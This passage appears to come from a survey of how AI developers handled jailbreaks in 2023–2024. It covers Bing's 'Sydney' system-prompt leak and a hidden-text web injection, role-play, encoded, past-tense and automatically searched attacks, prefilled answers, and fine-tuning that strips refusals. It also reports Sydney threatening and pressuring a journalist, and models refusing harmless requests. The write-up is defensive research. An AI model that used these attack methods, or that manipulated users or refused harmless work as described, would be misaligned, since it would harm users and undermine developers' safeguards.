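Microsoft faced similar trouble in February 2023 and visibly responded much faster. On 7 February it began offering a chatbot, built on an early version of GPT-4, in its Bing search engine. The next day, a Stanford student used a prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, including its internal name, "Sydney", which the prompt told it to keep secret. When people asked about its rules, the chatbot often replied with rants and threats. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it said it loved him and insisted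 that he belonged with it instead of with his wife.

About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the application end them if a user asked about the chatbot's feelings. It also changed the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model, a problem the five-turn limit addresses directly.

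None of these measures requires changing the model's weights. Some users could still bring Sydney back with special prompts, and one built a web page whose hidden text overrode the system prompt when Bing read it. The limit also applied to people who had never attacked the chatbot, and many users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns. It may also have retrained the model on the hostile conversations, but its public response consisted of system-level safeguards.

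### The attacks behind GPT-4's refusals

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size and most details of its training, citing competition and safety, but describes the safety work in some detail. GPT-4 had finished its initial training in August 2022, so the safety work began before ChatGPT was public and continued through ChatGPT's first three and a half months of use.

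Some of the attacks on GPT-4 came from more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. Experts can recognise dangerous answers that a crowdworker couldn't judge. One of their prompts got an early version of GPT-4 to produce steps for making a dangerous chemical. OpenAI collected more data to make the model better at refusing such requests, and the released version declined the same prompt.

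This is the report's clearest link between a type of attack and a change in training. But it is a single example, hand-picked by OpenAI, from an attacker the company had invited, and the report doesn't give the amount of data OpenAI added or how often the new refusals held.

OpenAI also had its labellers try to get the model to depart from the behaviour it wanted and rank the model's answers. OpenAI reports that training on those rankings made the model more robust but did "not fully solve" the problem of jailbreaks.

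OpenAI says it also drew on "data from prior model usage" to reduce the range of jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4. Its main set of prompts for training refusals came from what people had typed into its products, used with their consent. Classifiers and human reviewers sorted these prompts by type of content. OpenAI then added prompts from its red-teamers, other datasets and language models.

So Agarwal's remark has some written support. But production traffic contains jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests, and OpenAI doesn't give the share of each. It also doesn't name any public jailbreak that it used.

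### A reward for refusing, and for not refusing

After ordinary reinforcement learning from human rankings, GPT-4 still answered some harmful requests and refused some acceptable ones. An early version gave an overview of how to build a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought gaps in its instructions to labellers could be the cause, and it added what it called a rule-based reward model.

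1. The researchers write a rubric, a multiple-choice question about the model's answer. In a simple version, the choices are a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with forbidden content, and a safe answer that doesn't refuse.
2. GPT-4, the model in training, answers a prompt that the researchers have already sorted. It may be a request for illegal advice, or a question that is certainly safe to answer.
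3. A second GPT-4 model acts as a classifier. It reads the answer and the rubric, and sometimes the prompt as well, and picks one of the choices. It gets written instructions but no training for this particular job.
4. The choice determines an extra reward. On a harmful request, the model in training earns it for refusing. On a safe one, it earns it for not refusing. The training algorithm combines this with the score from the ordinary reward model and adjusts the weights.

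The two rewards can conflict. If labellers preferred long, preachy refusals, for example, the ordinary reward model would have learned to score those highly, while the rubric might require a short apology. OpenAI therefore rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data and gave the rule-based reward enough weight to override unwanted preferences.

To guard against over-refusal, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

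A year later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described OpenAI's successor to this method. It breaks the policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". For each statement, a language model estimates the probability p that it is true, and the reward becomes:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

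The weights w are positive for features that are desirable under the policy and negative for undesirable ones. The researchers fit them to examples of better and worse answers. If "is judgmental" had a weight of −2, for instance, an answer with a 90% chance of being judgmental would lose 1.8 points.

The rule-based method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness. A model trained on human safety rankings scored 91.7, lower than the 95.8 of a model trained only to be helpful. The human-feedback model was about as safe as the rule-based one but refused many more harmless requests. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave people at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped anyone outside the US. Fixing that kind of mistake in human labels often means relabelling data, whereas with written rules the researchers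 can change the rule.

### How well GPT-4 resisted

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed the company's policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On a public set of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

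These were large improvements for 2023, but they don't show how well the training worked against jailbreaks. The first two figures come from OpenAI's own test prompts, and all three compare models that differ in much more than their safety training.

The tests in *Do Anything Now* give a less flattering picture. They used the March 2023 versions of both models.

| Subject of the questions | GPT-3.5, asked directly | GPT-3.5, average jailbreak | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, average jailbreak |
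| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 9.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 24.0% | 51.2% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 44.2% | 68.5% |

GPT-4 resisted jailbreaks better on some subjects, but their average success rate was the same on both models. The most effective jailbreak succeeded 99.9% of the time on GPT-4.

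The two sets of results may be compatible. The 13 subjects include legal and financial advice, which OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to handle with care, not always refuse. The GPT-3.5 in this table may also have been better at refusing than the one in OpenAI's comparison, because it came after several ChatGPT updates. Even so, role-play prompts from public forums could undo most of GPT-4's training on subjects it was clearly supposed to refuse.

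OpenAI acknowledged that eliciting bad behaviour was "still possible" and published an example that used an adversarial system message, a system prompt written as an attack. It planned to apply lessons from real use, including attacks of this kind that it detected, to later updates.

### The same jailbreaks on later versions

The average success rate of the 55 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 was barely lower for the June version, the first update after Agarwal's statement, than for the March version. It fell sharply only in November. If OpenAI was adding users' jailbreaks to its training data by early 2023, one would expect the June version to have resisted them better.

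Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with a single attack. They put 100 sensitive questions inside the jailbreak with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a public collection site. OpenAI is unlikely to have missed such a popular prompt. GPT-3.5 answered all 100 questions in March and 96 in June.

GPT-4's answer rate under the same attack fell sharply between March and June, but the model also became more cautious in general. The share of questions it answered when asked plainly fell from 21% to 5%, so some of its new resistance may have been unrelated to jailbreaks. GPT-3.5's answer rate on plain questions rose from 2% to 8%.

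This can be reconciled with what OpenAI's staff said. OpenAI may have used the jailbreaks to train GPT-4 but not the June version of GPT-3.5, or it may have trained both models on them with little effect on the smaller one. OpenAI has not published enough to show which explanation, if either, is correct.

*Do Anything Now* also tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller, less popular groups. Their average success rate fell from 61.4% on the June version of GPT-3.5 to 16.2% on the November version, nearly as steep a drop as for the popular ones. This is puzzling because a simple list of famous prompts could not have caused the drop for less popular jailbreaks.

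Yet the new defence was easy to get around by changing the wording. Typos in 5% of the words raised the average success rate of the main jailbreaks from 10.3% to 38.8%. For the most effective jailbreak, typos in 10% of the words raised the rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original prompt. Whatever OpenAI had changed, the defence relied partly on how jailbreaks are usually written.

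### Did OpenAI fix whatever went viral?

Some users thought OpenAI was mainly fixing outputs that embarrassed it. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on the company's forum, one poster complained that the models had lost a lot of ability since March as OpenAI suppressed "silly screenshot" outputs.

Some evidence supports this. Leike had said that some of the examples the team worked on were viral tweets, and Agarwal had said that the team started with the worst things people were seeing. Jailbreak writers also seem to have believed that publicity was dangerous. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The group's jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit.

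If developers collect most of their attacks in public, their training data will contain many more attacks from people who want an audience than from people who keep a working method to themselves. Three of the 129 less popular jailbreaks still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version of GPT-3.5, and two of those three came from Discord.

But virality can't have been the only criterion. OpenAI's chemists and security experts were looking for failures that no one would have shared as funny screenshots, and the November defence worked against many jailbreaks that few people had seen.

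The poster also complained that a model trained to refuse jailbreaks built on fictional characters would refuse to play role-playing games. The post offered no measurements, but *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, characters and stories, which makes it hard to block the jailbreaks without also blocking the ordinary prompts.

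## Why trained refusals failed and what stricter ones cost, 2023 to 2024

People found jailbreaks for ChatGPT by trial and error, and it wasn't clear why they worked. In 2023 Wei and colleagues started from the popular ones and proposed two causes, both stemming from how developers train the models.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user who simply asks for the ending gets a refusal. If the user also asks for the reply in the voice of a gossipy friend who has just finished the book, a refusal would ignore a harmless instruction and be an odd continuation of that kind of text. The training to follow instructions and the training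 to predict text therefore both favour revealing the ending.

The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does. The publisher's safety data might contain thousands of requests for the ending, all in plain English. A model that learned Morse code in pre-training may understand the same request in Morse code and answer it, because its training never paired Morse code with a refusal.

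To test these ideas, the researchers sent harmful requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in 30 ways, including a control that left the request unchanged. They built most of the methods from the two principles and took four from JailbreakChat. The main set of 32 requests came from the GPT-4 report and from Anthropic's released red-team data, so the developers had already worked on requests like these. The researchers labelled every reply by hand.

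| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Request and reply in a computer text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective public jailbreak | 75% | 9% |
| Most effective combination of simple methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% |

The best methods did about as well on 317 further requests the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the methods worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

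Small changes to the attacks support the first explanation. Telling GPT-4 to open with an enthusiastic phrase worked on seven of the 32 requests, while telling it to open with a plain greeting worked on two. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight, and the opposite rules worked on none.

Three of the four user jailbreaks taken from JailbreakChat failed against Claude on every request, and the fourth worked on only 9%. Claude also refused a harmless question placed inside role-play jailbreaks, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1. Wei and colleagues infer from this behaviour that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, which seems likely because Anthropic's staff had noticed the weakness in 2022. If they are right, the training worked against role-play but left Claude open to several other kinds of attack, such as encoded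 requests.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models alone would not solve the problem. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT penalises a model for drifting too far from its pre-trained version, so the objective includes a trade-off between safety and the older goals at any model size. Greater ability can also create new vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret encoded requests, which protected it from them, while GPT-4 could interpret them and answered about a third. A filter can miss such requests if it runs on a weaker model that cannot interpret them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

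The most effective public jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. This shows that scale doesn't guarantee safety, though it may help.

Wei and colleagues could not see these models' training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Jain, Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) by training small models on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with an object, because the same task can be harmless with one object and harmful with another, as with "design" a "cycle" and "design" a "bomb". They then built artificial versions of both kinds of jailbreak.

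"What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning? A Mechanistic Study" (2024) found that safety fine-tuning slightly changed the models' weights, mainly affecting how they processed unsafe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced internal activations very like those of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them. The study found the same separation between safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to toy models.

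### Attacks found by a program

Every jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tested took some human ingenuity. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced most of that ingenuity with an automatic search. Their program searched for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program needed access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models. They looked for strings that worked on many requests and several models at once.

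Some of these universal jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. One possible reason is that Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. Developers could easily block the published strings, but anyone with the program could search for new ones.

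### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety fine-tuning had changed little beyond the opening of a model's reply. As a result, if the first few words agreed to a harmful request, models of the time mostly kept going, although a model that had learned not to give harmful instructions should have stopped.

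They took 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. At every position in an answer, they compared the probabilities that the safety-trained model and its pre-trained version gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the safety-trained model's probability for token w, q(w) is the pre-trained model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the pre-trained one would.

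Training can stop there because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. As an invented example, if a model starts a harmful answer half the time and completes 90% of those it starts, it gives a harmful answer 45% of the time. If training cuts how often it starts one to 0.1%, the total falls to 0.09%, though the model would still complete 90% of the answers it started.

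Neither stage of training corrects this. Human labellers do not write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never starts to help, so it is rarely penalised for continuing.

A pre-trained model with no safety training looks safe if someone else writes the start of a refusal for it. Qi and colleagues found that the pre-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with an apology and the beginning of a refusal.

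The researchers then tried to train a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came straight away, and half the time it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its normal behaviour.

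| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatic search, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatic search, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The top two rows test almost exactly what the model had practised. The automatic search, which is Zou and colleagues' method, is a better test of whether the training generalised. It became much less effective but still worked nearly a fifth of the time. On a general test of usefulness, in which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. (That test consists of ordinary requests, so it isn't much of a guide to over-refusal.)

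Fine-tuning can also remove shallow refusals easily. Six small weight updates using 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore has to worry about their training data as well as their prompts. When Qi and colleagues limited how far such fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens, the rate of harmful answers after a full run was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

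### A gap in the past tense, and a patch

Refusals failed to cover encodings and machine-made strings, perhaps because these are so different from ordinary language. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a gap in ordinary language too. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each.

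GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of those reworded in the past tense. Some of that rise comes from the number of tries, but a single rewording worked 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0% to 27%. These figures use GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o's rate on the reworded requests was 65% and 73% with two other judges, so the gap is clear but its exact size is uncertain. Rewording in the future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

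The same paper offers some evidence that developers fixed one attack but missed the next. Strings from Zou and colleagues' method, found using Vicuna, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers can patch later models against known attacks. They may be right, but strings tuned to Vicuna could also fail on GPT-4o because it is a different model. R2D2, an open-weight model, is a clearer case. Its developers had used adversarial training against the automatic search, yet it answered 98% of past-tense requests.

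Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can follow an attack into training and measure the result. They trained the model on 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a one-line refusal, and kept the other half for testing. They used the same refusals in every run but varied the number of ordinary conversations they added, from roughly 19,300 down to about 900. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

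| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch clearly worked on new requests. The mix with 5% refusals gave almost all the benefit, and larger shares mainly made the model refuse harmless requests. The test used the same kind of rewording as the training, so the table doesn't show that the model had become safer in general. It does show that anyone who knows about the attack can patch it easily, and that how often the patched model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on the rest of the training mix.

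### When a model refuses harmless questions

By then users had been complaining for a year that chatbots, particularly Meta's Llama 2, refused safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some mention violence in a video game, and others ask for a definition or a historical fact. The test also includes unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

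Röttger and colleagues read the replies themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway.

| Model | Safe prompts, full refusal | Safe prompts, partial refusal | Unsafe prompts, full refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
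| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 misread the prompt about a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games and films. GPT-4 refused nearly as many of the unsafe prompts while refusing far fewer safe ones, so the trade-off in this table isn't fixed.

Röttger and colleagues think the cause is lexical overfitting: the model has learned to react to words such as "kill" regardless of context. If "kill" appears in the safety data almost only in harmful requests, the model can do well enough in training by refusing whenever the word appears. The researchers could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

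The comparison separates the effect of the system prompt from that of the weights. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals by more than half, to 14%, and the remaining refusals must come from the model itself. Meta dropped the prompt in response to an early version of this work and other criticism. Outside testing therefore helped change a released model's behaviour, although Meta changed only the recommended instructions, not the weights.

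Meta had found the same problem in its own tests. For *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from zero to about 100,000 safety examples. Annotators created the safety data by writing prompts meant to provoke bad answers. More safety data greatly improved the safety scores without lowering the average helpfulness score.

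False refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, or from one refusal to eight, and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but chosen to look dangerous. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this because very few ordinary prompts are borderline. One of the borderline prompts asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model warned the user about cocaine. When asked for comedy roast jokes, the version trained on 10% of the safety data supplied one with a mild warning, while the version trained on half of it refused and lectured the user on respect.

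### What changed in the training mix

Meta had already limited one source of over-refusal in Llama 2. It used a method called context distillation, in which it added a safety instruction before a prompt, collected the model's more careful answer, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. On harmless prompts, the method caused more false refusals and vague replies. Meta therefore used it only on adversarial prompts, and only where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the original.

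A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) treats false refusals as something to tune from the start. Meta tried different mixes of safety and helpfulness data and measured how often the model broke the rules or refused wrongly. The right balance was harder to find for smaller models, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to be about as safe. The Llama papers record this change in how Meta chose its mix but don't tie it to XSTest or to any particular jailbreak. Publicly released safety datasets, such as WildJailbreak, also came to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

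The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety data made of bare refusals with data that gave only the reason a request was harmful. A small Llama 3.1 model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 256 bare refusals, and 16% after training on 2,048. The model trained on reasons alone answered 71% with either 256 or 1,024 examples, and it complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. When the training data put a refusal before the reason, the model answered fewer than 40% of the safe prompts. Some of the over-refusal in the past-tense experiment may therefore have come from its one-line apologies rather than from training on the attack itself.

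### Newer evidence on the causes

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that ordinary safety training is shallow, and suggests that it doesn't have to be. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages lowered the probabilities of the tokens in an unsafe answer about three times as much in total as a standard method did, and that the advantage held between the 20th and 100th tokens. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallow, and has the model assess the request before it commits to a reply.

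*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer went on, but the signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations contained the information needed to stop, but the model didn't use it when generating text normally.

A refusal can also hide how close a model came to answering. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models that refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next token. The total probability of harmful answers among the other likely continuations was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for a Mistral model. Under the worst of 18 jailbreak templates, it rose to about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for the Mistral model, so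 firmly refusing the plain request did not protect a model once the wording changed.

The evidence on mismatched generalisation is more divided. In a small test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) raised attack success from 14.3% to 71.4% by combining known techniques. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate safe and unsafe examples of the same work in simulated drone flight and customer-management software. The models learned both behaviours about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well than the unsafe behaviour. This suggests that safety may sometimes be harder to generalise even when the training data is equally broad.

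But *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found better transfer in AI agents trained to respect limits on their actions. The training reduced profitable violations on new tasks, with reworded rules, and even when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. The agents also did more when the rules allowed it. They were learning to follow a stated permission, which may generalise more easily than judging which requests are harmful.

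## User attacks turned into open training data, 2023 to 2024

When a model's refusals fail on kinds of request its safety data doesn't cover, the obvious remedy is to find more of those requests and retrain. Meta and Microsoft did this repeatedly with invited attackers and published some figures on the results. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities instead used attacks by ordinary users, taken from public logs of chatbot conversations. They released the resulting data and tested its effect, so outsiders can trace these attacks most of the way from the user to the trained model.

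### Rounds of attack and retraining at Meta and Microsoft

Meta had more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors attack Llama 2. Some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. After each conversation, the attacker recorded the type of risk and rated how serious it was. Meta used data from each exercise to fine-tune the model, then had people attack the new version.

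The failures changed over the rounds. According to *Llama 2*, early versions gave unsafe answers without saying they were inappropriate. Slightly later versions had not yet learned to refuse, and said the content was inappropriate but provided it anyway. Attackers could also get past early versions by asking for a song or a poem, or by phrasing the request in positive, empowering language.

Meta mainly measured how many successful prompts each attacker found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. The hourly figure is more informative because attackers could write new prompts, whereas the 90% figure is based on prompts from exercises whose data Meta had used in training. But the hourly figure also depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and Meta was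 refining the model in other ways between rounds.

Microsoft used a similar process, which it called a "break-fix" cycle, for Phi-3, a family of small models first released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes five stages, which Microsoft repeated several times:

1. The training team assembles safety data from public and in-house sources.
2. It mixes this with other data and trains the model.
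3. It tests several versions and picks candidates for release.
4. A separate Microsoft red team attacks the candidates.
5. The weaknesses from stages 3 and 4 guide the next round of training.

The red team used public jailbreaks in the fourth stage, when it imitated two kinds of user. One simply asked for harmful content. The other tried encodings, gradual escalation and well-known jailbreaks, including a variant of "Do Anything Now". Microsoft then made new training data for specific risks the team reported. It also reused public datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had GPT-4 write new answers to improve some of them.

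After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of the red team's prompts. This shows that Microsoft fixed much of what its red team had found, but it is weaker evidence of how the models would handle new attacks, because the same team's findings had guided the repairs. Over-refusal remained a problem. Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, refused 23% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 2% of them and also refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini did. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks in four languages but was vulnerable to role-play spread over several turns.

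### Two logs of real conversations

Meta's and Microsoft's attackers attacked chatbots as part of their job. To learn what people try on their own, researchers need records of real conversations, which companies rarely share. Two academic projects collected these records by offering free chatbots, and then published what people typed.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of one million conversations with 25 models, recorded on their website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side without an account. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses. The researchers kept unsafe conversations in the data so that others could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 54,000 conversations, or 5%, but the true number is probably higher because the tool missed many harmful messages.

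Many of the attacks in this log were on a model with little protection, because roughly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default. The tool flagged a user's message in 15,925 of the Vicuna conversations and a reply in 13,463. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the figures were 831 and 53. When Zheng and colleagues tried 50 jailbreaks from the log on several models, 66% worked on a newer Vicuna, 34% on GPT-4 and 16% on Llama 2.

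Zheng and colleagues also used hostile messages as training data. They fine-tuned a small Vicuna model to recognise harmful content, using 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, along with ordinary messages and explanations by GPT-4. Its F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.36, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen harmful test messages that its previous version had missed.

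Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the second log, *WildChat*, by putting two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. It contains just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of the users' messages as toxic. OpenAI's tool classified 89% of the toxic messages as sexual.

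Many users pasted in jailbreaks they had found online. Zhao and colleagues counted nearly 10,000 uses of the seven most prominent ones. "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, but drew a toxic reply only 16% of the time. A prompt for erotic fiction, which 211 people used, succeeded 62% of the time. The difference may come from how success was measured rather than from OpenAI's defenses. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a toxicity classifier flagged the reply, and erotic fiction is much more likely to be flagged than, say, advice on fraud.

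The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. In the tests in *Do Anything Now*, however, the June version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks barely better than the March version. Both findings could be right if the update mostly affected sexual content, but the only evidence from WildChat that the update caused the drop is its timing.

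Neither log represents the general public, but their biases are useful for collecting attacks. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models. WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names.

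### From users' messages to training data

*WildTeaming at Scale* mined both logs for jailbreak tactics, the separate tricks that make up an attack. It started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To find the real attacks among them, it sent each user message to a model with light safety training and kept those that drew a harmful reply. This left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

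They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics, which GPT-4 used as a starting point for analysing the full set. For each prompt, GPT-4 separated the underlying request from the tactics and described any new ones. For example, if someone asks for a forbidden recipe as a scene in a comedy, with a content warning at the top, the recipe is the request, and the comedy and the warning are two tactics. GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics in all, and grouping those with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

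Users' attacks contained an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's paid red team. This difference may help explain why training on older public data gave so little protection against jailbreaks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the users' prompts were included only if they had already worked against a model. Prompts from WildChat, whose users used OpenAI's models, contained more tactics on average than those from LMSYS-Chat-1M (6.9 against 5.5).

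Next, the researchers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using random combinations of the tactics. Two classifiers discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The new method succeeded against GPT-4 about as often as PAIR, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly revises its own attack (80% versus 79%). The new method was better at finding several different attacks for the same request. This variety is useful because training on near-copies of one attack probably does little to help a model resist others.

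The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Source of the prompt | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal with an explanation |
| Plain harmless, but similar to a harmful request | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Helpful answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Plain harmful requests rewritten with users' tactics | The refusal from the plain version |
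| Adversarial harmless, written like a jailbreak | 78,706 | Plain harmless requests rewritten with users' tactics | Helpful answer |

The training prompts contain users' tactics but not their messages. Models wrote the requests, combined the tactics and supplied the responses. Users had no say in which responses counted as good, which avoids the problem that trolls posed for BlenderBot 3. However, the prompts read somewhat like model output, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompts don't fully resemble what people type.

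### What each kind of example contributes

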